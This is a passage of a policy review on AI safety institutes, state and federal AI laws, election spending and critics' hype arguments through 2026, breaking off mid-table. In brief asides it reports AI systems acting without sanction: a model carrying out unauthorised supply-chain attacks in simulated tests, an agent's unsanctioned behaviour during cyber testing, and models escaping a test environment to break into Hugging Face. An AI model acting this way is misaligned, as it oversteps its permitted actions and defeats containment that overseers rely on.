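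The defence is weaker on the subjects the institute gave up. Kyle's department could fund research on bias, but a funding competition does not give researchers regular access to unreleased models. If the only state testers with that access study security, officials will learn about other harms later and mostly from outsiders. A government can reasonably accept that drawback, though Kyle's letter did not mention it.

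The evidence partly supports the warning about narrowing. Wider questions received less attention at both institutes, as the weak version predicts, and in Britain the experts themselves seem to have started this shift. The strong version fails because politicians made the formal decisions, and because the risk that was hardest to measure stayed on the British agenda while an easily measured one was dropped.

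### Testing by consent

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that the British institute's research would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which the leading companies had promised to the taskforce. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. A company could therefore refuse access or ignore a bad result without breaking any rule.

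In April 2024 Politico reported that, among the major companies, only Google DeepMind had come close to giving the institute the promised access to models before release. The institute could do little except keep asking. Access improved later that year, when British and American testers jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies suffered no consequences for the delay, as the weak version of the dependence claim predicts.

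The strong version predicts that testers would avoid embarrassing the companies that give them access, and the evidence from autumn 2026 goes against it. On 28 September the AI Security Institute published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software or services that the real target relies on. The institute also published an incident report about an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cyber testing, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work still to do.

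The September finding is better evidence of independence than the more famous one in December. A company can use news of a model's extraordinary hacking ability as advertising, and OpenAI had already given its models its own highest rating for cyber risk. But no customer wants an agent that attacks things without permission. Two months later, the institute was reporting on OpenAI's newest model with its safeguards off, which would have been very hard to arrange without the company's help, so the institute does not seem to have lost access by publishing bad news.

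This still leaves the institute reliant on companies' goodwill. Its December tests covered only OpenAI's models, though the researchers said they expected to test other companies' models in future. The reason may be ordinary, such as a lack of time. But if a company withheld a model from the hardest test, the institute would have no legal power to require it.

### The order against Anthropic

In the United States, the balance of power between government and companies changed abruptly in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which developers of the strongest models could volunteer to let the government examine them first.

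The procedure had three steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency would build a secret benchmark of hacking ability within 60 days, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.
2. A model that passed the benchmark's threshold would become a "covered frontier model". K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) noted that the director of the NSA would control this classified label.
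3. The developer could then give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners received the model. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounted.

This is a much clearer case of narrowing than anything in Britain. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at helping design a pathogen could apparently stay below the threshold. CAISI, the civilian body that already had agreements with companies, was not one of the three agencies in charge, and its parent department was added to the consultations only after the May draft. But officials chose hacking because Mythos had just alarmed them, not because academic experts knew how to measure it, so the order adds little support for the strong version.

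Trump had expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created one without legislation, and that the courts would stop any attempt. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department instead applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew both. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, the publicly available version of Mythos. Anthropic got its models back on 1 July, a month before the voluntary testing process was due to be ready.

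OpenAI seems to have learned from this. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government approved a broad launch on 8 July, and concludes that the programme was voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view two weeks before the approval. Their agreement is some evidence for that view, because the two groups disagree about so much else.

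They may still have overstated how settled the system was. The government had stopped one company's models and asked another to wait, but two cases in a month are not enough to show a stable licensing regime. The Center accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Its main objection was that this administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, so nobody could rule out revenge. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with that aim but called the system "arbitrary, post-hoc".

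It is unclear what independent experts contributed to the decision. CAISI had worked with Anthropic since 2024 and was in the department that issued the controls. If its testers found Fable dangerous, publishing even a short summary of their findings would have made the decision easier to defend. If nobody asked them, the government made an important decision without using the expertise it had built up.

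### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August and later sued. In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a new clearinghouse on software flaws, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement.

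On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the official index of the 30 withheld records, which totalled 60 pages. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

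Some secrecy is easy to justify. Publishing a benchmark would show attackers which skills worry the NSA, and might help a company train a model to score just below the threshold. But officials could presumably name the law they are relying on, or explain how a company may appeal, without helping attackers.

Conner, who had also written the Center's article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain because the British institute's best-known work is on American models, and a US rule against sharing them could end much of it. The December results suggest that no such rule has stopped OpenAI so far, but British officials would have little say if one did.

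Cremer and Kemp warned in 2021 that fear of catastrophe could move decisions about technology into military and intelligence agencies. Something close to this happened in 2026, when the NSA controlled a classified threshold and the public could not read the rules. These events only partly confirm the warning, because the immediate fear was of hacking rather than extinction and Trump did not claim emergency powers over AI, but they are the best evidence so far for that part of their argument.

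The evidence, mostly British, partly supports the warning that the institutes would depend on the companies. The British institute needed the companies' consent and had to wait for it, as the weak version predicts, but it later published findings that are unlikely to have pleased OpenAI. The American events of 2026 also count against the strong version, but they are less reassuring, because Anthropic and OpenAI ended up waiting for the government's permission under rules that outside experts could not read. Politicians had also changed both institutes easily, as when a minister redirected the British one in a speech and a commerce secretary remade the American one in a press release.

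## Did the safety community neglect politics?

Technical skill did not protect the government institutes from politicians who wanted to change them. Cremer and Kemp had warned in 2021 that experts on existential risk neglected politics, and critics now make at least three accusations of this kind against the AI safety community:

- It stayed out of politics.
- It took part, but as experts and donors without a public base.
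- It misjudged who would oppose it.

The first two accusations can't both be true of the same people at the same time, so each needs a separate score for each period. There is also a simpler explanation for the community's defeats, which is that it was small and new and faced some of the richest companies in the world, so it might have lost at first however well it understood politics.

### Experts and a billionaire in 2022

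In 2022 the community had people in government and a very rich political donor, but hardly anyone was trying to interest the public in advanced AI. Researchers with safety-linked funding had joined the Biden administration and were helping to design the chip controls. The Future of Life Institute was lobbying the European Union to cover general-purpose models in its AI Act. PauseAI, the best-known protest group, did not yet exist.

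The donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, funded a group that spent more than $10 million in a Democratic congressional primary in Oregon to support Carrick Flynn, who had researched AI policy at Oxford and at Georgetown's CSET. Flynn campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. In May 2022 he lost by about two to one to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, after the outside money became an issue in the race. Most first-time candidates lose, so the result proves little about Flynn. But the campaign closely matches the second accusation, because a billionaire backed an expert in a district where few people had asked for either. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed six months after the primary, and for years afterwards opponents could use his name against anyone connected with effective altruism.

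The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 was a more public appeal. Frazier (2024), a law professor, judged in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the letter had won headlines and retweets without slowing anything down. Frazier wrote in May 2024 that the next few months would show whether the community was a movement that could mobilise popular support or just a collection of people with similar worries. A California bill was about to test this.

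### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 that February. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or for an imminent threat to public safety.

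The bill had a broader coalition than the critics' description suggests. A California Senate committee analysis named three co-sponsors. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in the safety community. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms. The third, Economic Security California Action, works on economic inequality. The analysis listed labour organisations as supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous scientists in AI, also backed the bill.

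The bill's opponents still found the donors easy to attack. Fortune (2024) noted that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, and quoted a tweet by Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Tan replied to a list of supporters with effective altruist ties by writing "EA just doing EA things," without discussing the contents of the bill.

The companies' objections were more substantial. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. OpenAI also said that the federal government should handle national-security risks and, according to Fortune (2024), that companies might leave California. Supporters had some reason to expect a more favourable response from OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license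 powerful models. The California Assembly committee that examined SB 1047 stressed that the bill created no licensing system. OpenAI was therefore opposing a milder rule than the one Altman had requested, though the bill was state legislation and his request was for a federal agency.

Two other groups of opponents, California Democrats in Congress and academics, were probably harder to foresee. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Zoe Lofgren feared that it would damage open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). The bill also divided the universities, and even the people who worked on alignment. Faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and students from seven University of California campuses and two private universities dismissed its benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" in a statement publicised by CalChamber (2024),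 the state chamber of commerce's news service. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress listed individual critics, including Quintin Pope, who had published alignment research on LessWrong.

Wiener made large concessions. He replaced the bill's proposed new state agency with a nine-member board and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed.

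The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly just required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The sponsors said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Losing campaigners usually make such claims, and the movement was small in 2024. Supporters had favourable polls, but no organised voters whom a governor had to fear.

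### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for workable rules. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around their report. His California Senate office said the bill would "codify" what leading companies had already promised to do voluntarily. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
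|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
| Main duty | Follow a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
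| Penalty | Up to 10% of the training run's computing cost for a first violation | Up to $1 million |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Anthropic's position | Mildly favourable after amendments | Support |
| Result | Veto | Law |

The first evidence for calling this learning is the vote on SB 53, which passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 45–7, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The Senate vote is weaker evidence, because in May 2025 the bill contained little beyond whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July, before the Assembly voted in September. The sponsors had kept most of their coalition, won over a frontier company and started from a report that the governor had requested.

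In exchange, they gave up the parts of SB 1047 most likely to constrain a company. Under SB 53, officials can punish a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for writing a weak one, and the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The bill became weaker still in the last weeks of drafting. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes a version that protected whistleblowers who were contractors and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The Assembly analysis of the September amendments records that contractors lost their protection and that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of training the largest models.

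One cut removed the requirement that companies publish their risk assessments of models they use only internally. They send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office instead. This cut looks worse now than it did then, because by late 2026 some of the most serious worries inside Anthropic and OpenAI were about models they had not released.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain why he signed SB 53, because that law too applies only to large developers. He more plausibly signed it because it dropped the liability and shutdown rules and the companies no longer fought as hard. The sponsors learned how to get a bill signed, but whether they also retreated depends on how much of SB 1047 they could have kept. The veto suggests that they could not have kept its liability rules under Newsom. If Mowshowitz was right about what most of SB 1047 did, SB 53 preserved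 its core.

New York's RAISE Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025. It required the largest developers to keep safety plans and to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In both states, safety bills won clear majorities in the legislature, and the governor then had the most say over how much became law. Safety groups could persuade legislators with experts and a modest coalition, but they had much less leverage over governors.

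### The fight over state laws

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could have cancelled all of this. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Safety groups opposed the ban, but they were a small part of the alliance that defeated it, and few of its members were thinking about superintelligence. State attorneys general and Republican governors wanted to keep their powers, parents' groups wanted rules on chatbots, and populists on the right distrusted the technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, made the decisive break when she abandoned a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years. The ban's defeat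 was the safety community's biggest legislative victory up to then.

A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order served industry lobbyists at the expense of consumers and advocates who had spent years pushing for state rules. The order made SB 53 and the RAISE Act more expensive to enforce and gave other states a reason to hesitate, but it did not repeal either law, since a president cannot strike down a state law by order.

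By late 2026 the bargaining was mostly about what Congress should offer in return for overriding the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combined federal rules for the strongest models with pre-emption of state laws. Safety advocates hoped for tougher rules and narrower pre-emption.

### Rival campaign groups

Opponents of regulation in the AI industry prepared early for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025. It had more than $100 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The money came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wanted light regulation and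 a single set of national rules, and its donors often warned that strict rules would help China.

The safety side responded with a network called Public First. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, and that Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs. Gage distinguishes this network from a newer group of "AI populists", who care less about the technology than about who controls it. Teachers' and professors' unions provided some of the populists' money.

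| | Leading the Future | Public First | AI populist groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive and staff | AI workers, education unions, Democratic donors |
| Aim | Light federal rules that override the states | Binding rules for frontier companies, with support in both parties | Make AI industry money toxic |
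| November 2026 | Lost most of its competitive races | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost | All 11 targets lost |

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in which Bores ran for a New York City congressional seat. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Despite the safety side's nearly two-to-one spending advantage, Bores came second to Micah Lasher. It is hard to say which side won, because the industry removed an author of the RAISE Act from the race but the nomination went to someone who had also campaigned on AI safety.

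Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the industry's groups changed tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. According to Sledge's figures, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, so published totals may not show all of its activity. By the count Gage uses, the industry network and its allies spent $27.9 million on candidates, while the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million.

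These figures are evidence against the view that the safety community is politically timid, but they strongly support the accusation about donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put Anthropic among a tiny group of companies, executives and investors that had given over $180 million to influence AI policy. Public First wants regulation and Leading the Future mostly doesn't, which is a large difference. Even so, the safety side's main source of campaign money had become a single frontier company that would have to obey the rules it was paying to promote.

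### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer, Hashim (2026) thought that AI had decided people's votes only in some local contests, but he expected the result to decide what happened to AI. Industry groups had done badly and, in his view, safety groups had "won big", so he expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money. He predicted a strong law on frontier AI in the first months of 2027, possibly with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The law would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

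WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, described AI as a larger part of the campaign. It said that many factors had produced the result, but that AI stood out as a newly prominent issue in both parties. It predicted that AI would top the new Congress's agenda and advised companies to prepare for hearings and subpoenas. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* went a little further, attributing the Democrats' victories partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI.

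The readings conflict less than they seem to, because an issue can be prominent in a campaign without changing many votes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people asked about a particular issue often say it matters, and most of these voters probably chose the party they would have chosen anyway. Each source also has an interest. WilmerHale sells advice on surviving investigations, and Transformer's main funder has spent years pushing for the kind of laws Hashim expects.

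Hashim's claim that safety groups won big needs more qualification. Public First's winning Democrats ran in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere, including Kansas and Texas. Its Republicans mostly lost, with Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the exception. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the industry network beat the Republican backed by the safety network. Party seems to have mattered far more than AI money. Gage points out that the same caution applies to the populists' eleven successes. However, one of their defeated targets was a Democrat in Los Angeles, whose loss a Democratic wave cannot explain.

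The industry's results deserve the same scrutiny. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) observed that the AI and cryptocurrency groups were undefeated only in races they were always going to win. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

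The local ballot measures are better evidence about public opinion because people voted directly on AI infrastructure. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of the 41 measures. Cremer and Kemp had expected ordinary citizens to be more cautious than their governments, and in these votes they were. In the essay *A generative election*, the technology critic Merchant (2026) attributed the anger to data centres and tech oligarchs. WilmerHale listed job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the issues candidates talked about. None of these is the danger that brought most people into AI safety. In *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025), the Institute for Family Studies had already described the backlash against data centres as a grassroots movement separate from the rival super PACs.

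The public was therefore a potential ally, much as Cremer and Kemp suggested, but other people had organised it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi, one of the bill's best-known opponents, had held for decades. But voters who want cheaper electricity may be satisfied with laws that do nothing about dangerous models. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expected the winners to divide, because they were many different types of Democrats who agreed on little.

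### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Anthropic was financing one side of the election, it was in a legal fight with the American military. The company had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems.

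Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood. Both decisions can stand for now because they concern different laws, but they give opposite impressions of why the government acted.

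Critics could call this a misjudgement. Amodei had argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to stay militarily ahead, but his company's most dangerous opponent turned out to be a democracy's defence department. A company that helps to arm a government has limited control over what the government does next, and scholars of institutions and power warn about this kind of problem. But Anthropic may have understood the risk and kept to its conditions anyway. If so, it was accepting the consequences of acting on a principle, and the episode can't be used to judge its political foresight. The appeals court's reasoning matters beyond this case because many safety measures also depend on a developer's continuing control over its model's behaviour.

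### Insularity, and the case for restraint

Members of the safety community have criticised its insularity at least as sharply as outsiders have. Transformer's article on the subject recounts the reasons David Krueger heard from non-academic safety researchers for not publishing in ordinary scientific venues: they were too busy, they did not know how to write such papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The article argues that researchers gained speed this way but gave up the public trust that academic science inherits. Most American adults say they are confident that scientists act in the public's interest, but safety researchers can't count on that confidence if they do not look or behave like other scientists.

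The statement against SB 1047 shows the harm that neglecting politics could do. Hinton and Bengio's support gave the bill prestige, but hundreds of junior academics in Californian computer science departments had never worked with the people behind it. Many of them depended on open models and feared losing access. A community with more friends in those departments would probably have heard the objection before the bill was written, and might have addressed it.

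The safety community missed other possible allies too. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) describes the "trust and safety" staff who spent two decades dealing with fraud, child abuse and incitement on social media. Vykhrest, who did such work at TikTok, found that these staff and AI safety researchers mostly held separate discussions, although many of their problems were similar. One lesson from platforms was to involve, from the start, the people most likely to be harmed, but AI safety still relied heavily on technical experts attacking a model to find its faults.

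The community's best defence is that its early restraint kept AI safety from becoming identified with one party. If it had built a mass movement in 2022, the argument goes, most recruits would have come from the left, and Republicans would have opposed the cause before thinking about it. Some evidence supports this. In 2025 Republicans in the California Senate voted for the early version of SB 53, and almost the entire US Senate voted against pre-emption. Such bipartisan votes are rare in America on issues like climate change.

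But restraint doesn't fully explain why the 2025 coalition against pre-emption held together. Governors and parents had their own reasons to join, and would have had them even if safety groups had been recruiting members for years. A group can also stay out of party politics and still work with the public, for example through churches, professional associations and unions. And the best-known safety donor of 2022 was involved in party politics.

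The protection may now be weakening. Public First funded a two-party strategy in 2026, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. But Sean Spicer, a former press secretary to Trump, urged the party in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) to win the issue back by 2028 by writing Trump's own AI accord into law, which would mean competing for safety-minded voters. If the party takes that advice, the defence of restraint will look stronger.

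### Scoring the three accusations

| Accusation | 2022 | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out of politics | Partly borne out | Not borne out | Not borne out | Not borne out |
| Had no public base | Borne out | Partly borne out | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
| Misjudged its opponents | Cannot be scored | Partly borne out | Not borne out | Cannot be scored |

The first accusation, that the safety community neglected politics, was partly true in 2022, when the community was active in Washington and Brussels but almost absent from public argument about AI. The accusation makes little sense after the pause letter and SB 1047. The community's spending as of 2026 also shows that it does not ignore politics.

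The second warning has held up best. Youth groups and unions made it less true from 2024 onwards, and the votes of 2025 and 2026 showed that many people wanted AI regulated. Yet the safety groups did not organise most of those people and, by 2026, depended on Anthropic for much of their campaign money. A simpler explanation is that a small field was bound to lose to rich companies. That explains the SB 1047 veto about as well as the lack of a popular base does, but it does not explain Bores's defeat, because his supporters had more money than his opponents.

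It is harder to show that the safety community misjudged its opponents, because few people recorded whom they expected to fight. Opposition from academics and Wiener's late concessions in 2024 suggest that the sponsors of SB 1047 were surprised. In 2025 they evidently had thought about their opponents, because they chose a bill that the governor could accept and at least one frontier company would support. The Democratic wave in 2026 makes it hard to tell whether the safety network chose its candidates badly, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what its leaders expected the Pentagon to do. The clearest misjudgement that year was by Leading the Future, which began with over $100 million and underestimated how many voters disliked what it was defending.

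## Where the critics were wrong or silent

The critics were more accurate about institutions than about the technology. They made two claims about hype that should be judged separately: that the feared abilities were far off or imaginary, and that frightening talk helps companies sell AI.

### Did the feared abilities arrive?

In March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues objected to the pause letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", and they were largely right about the systems then on sale. Their objection becomes a forecast only if it is given a date. The weak version is that language models in late 2026 would still be unable to do original intellectual work, or to act on their own against their operators' instructions, and the strong version is that this kind of technology never could.

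Critics kept saying something close to the strong version for years. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) criticized the media and some researchers for crediting AI with general reasoning without any foundation. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) collected later examples. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in 2025 that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". That December, the technology writer Cory Doctorow called AI "just a word guessing program". According to The New York Review of Books, chatbots rearrange fragments of earlier writing but do not transcend them.

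Such statements popularise a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which compared language models to "stochastic parrots" that string likely words together without knowing what they refer to. This is roughly right about the mechanism, since a model does produce its answer piece by piece, according to probabilities. But the mechanism puts no obvious limit on what the answer can contain. A model has to get the mathematics right to continue a difficult proof correctly for thousands of lines.

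Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, which reject any step that does not follow, however plausible it looks. Claude could not have copied the proof from earlier writing, because nobody had found one.

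The other half of the weak version failed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In January, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) had published a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold and unsupported claims, which was probably fair, since some of the papers depended on machines becoming conscious. But they also wrote that futures in which AI escapes control "can neither be proven or disproven", and six months later investigators were examining a small example of such an escape. In May the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, had called it "a scandal" that a 1990s dream of superintelligence still shaped debate. Superintelligence has not arrived, so their main criticism has not been refuted, but machines getting out of control was part of the same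 dream.

Events since 2022 do not support either version of the claim about hype. Nordmann's older complaint, that ethicists quietly drop the "if" from their arguments, still applies to arguments about extinction, which remains hypothetical, but no longer to those about AI that hacks or evades its operators. The claim that Claude does not "understand" the Riemann hypothesis cannot be tested, because people who make it rarely say what a model would have to do to change their minds.

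Some critics have adjusted their views. According to Kagan-Kans, The Nation had written that AI knows things only as a calculator does. In September 2026 the magazine published Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, had written in 2024 that a catastrophe was much more likely to come from failed alignment than from a malignant machine. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, still rejects most science-fiction scenarios but says that AI is already hacking its way out of containers. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy" and notes that Bender and Mitchell both wrote updates on it this year. Bender's general position has changed little. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies that exists or soon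 will. The point is reasonable for a label that covers both protein prediction and face recognition, but it has no bearing on what the best language models can do.

### Who gains from frightening talk?

The claim about advertising has held up better because it does not depend on the technology failing. Aschenbrenner raised an investment fund on the thesis of his essay about superintelligence, and that thesis could be true. *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (澎湃新闻, October 2026), an interview with Gebru, warns in its headline that companies must not use a "model out of control" as an excuse to escape liability, a warning that matters more if models do get out of control.

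*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement by STS scholars. It describes five "decoys", subjects of debate that draw attention away from how a few companies and investors are gathering money, data centres and political influence. In the safety decoy, talk of existential risk makes AI companies look best placed to manage the danger. In the inevitability decoy, the promise of a coming breakthrough attracts investment today, and the predicted date can always be pushed back. Neither decoy requires the companies to lie about what their models can do.

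The general version of the argument is too broad to score. Vertesi and colleagues also count debates about job losses, consultation with affected communities and some demands for regulation as helping the industry. If nearly every response to AI strengthens the companies, it is hard to think of an event that would count against the theory.

The weak form of the marketing claim is that some sellers gained from frightening talk about AI, and Aschenbrenner's fund is enough to support it. The strong form is that the talk persists mainly because it sells AI. *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) asks whether the whole apocalyptic story is "a massive marketing scheme". *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, refers to "AI safety" grifters.

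The claim that fear of AI serves as advertising is partly borne out, but several facts count against its strong form. People were worrying about superintelligence long before companies sold chatbots. If fear were good for sales, the investors behind Leading the Future would have had little reason to campaign against the people spreading it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos's hacking skills also alarmed officials, who soon forced the model off the market. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account of the boom, in which ChatGPT attracted investment and the investment then made people worry.

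### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A House of Lords committee later took a milder view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but did not rule out catastrophe. Hardly anyone on either side had tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present risks.

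Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives distract the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter.

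The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction claim predicts that they should also have made people less worried about present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
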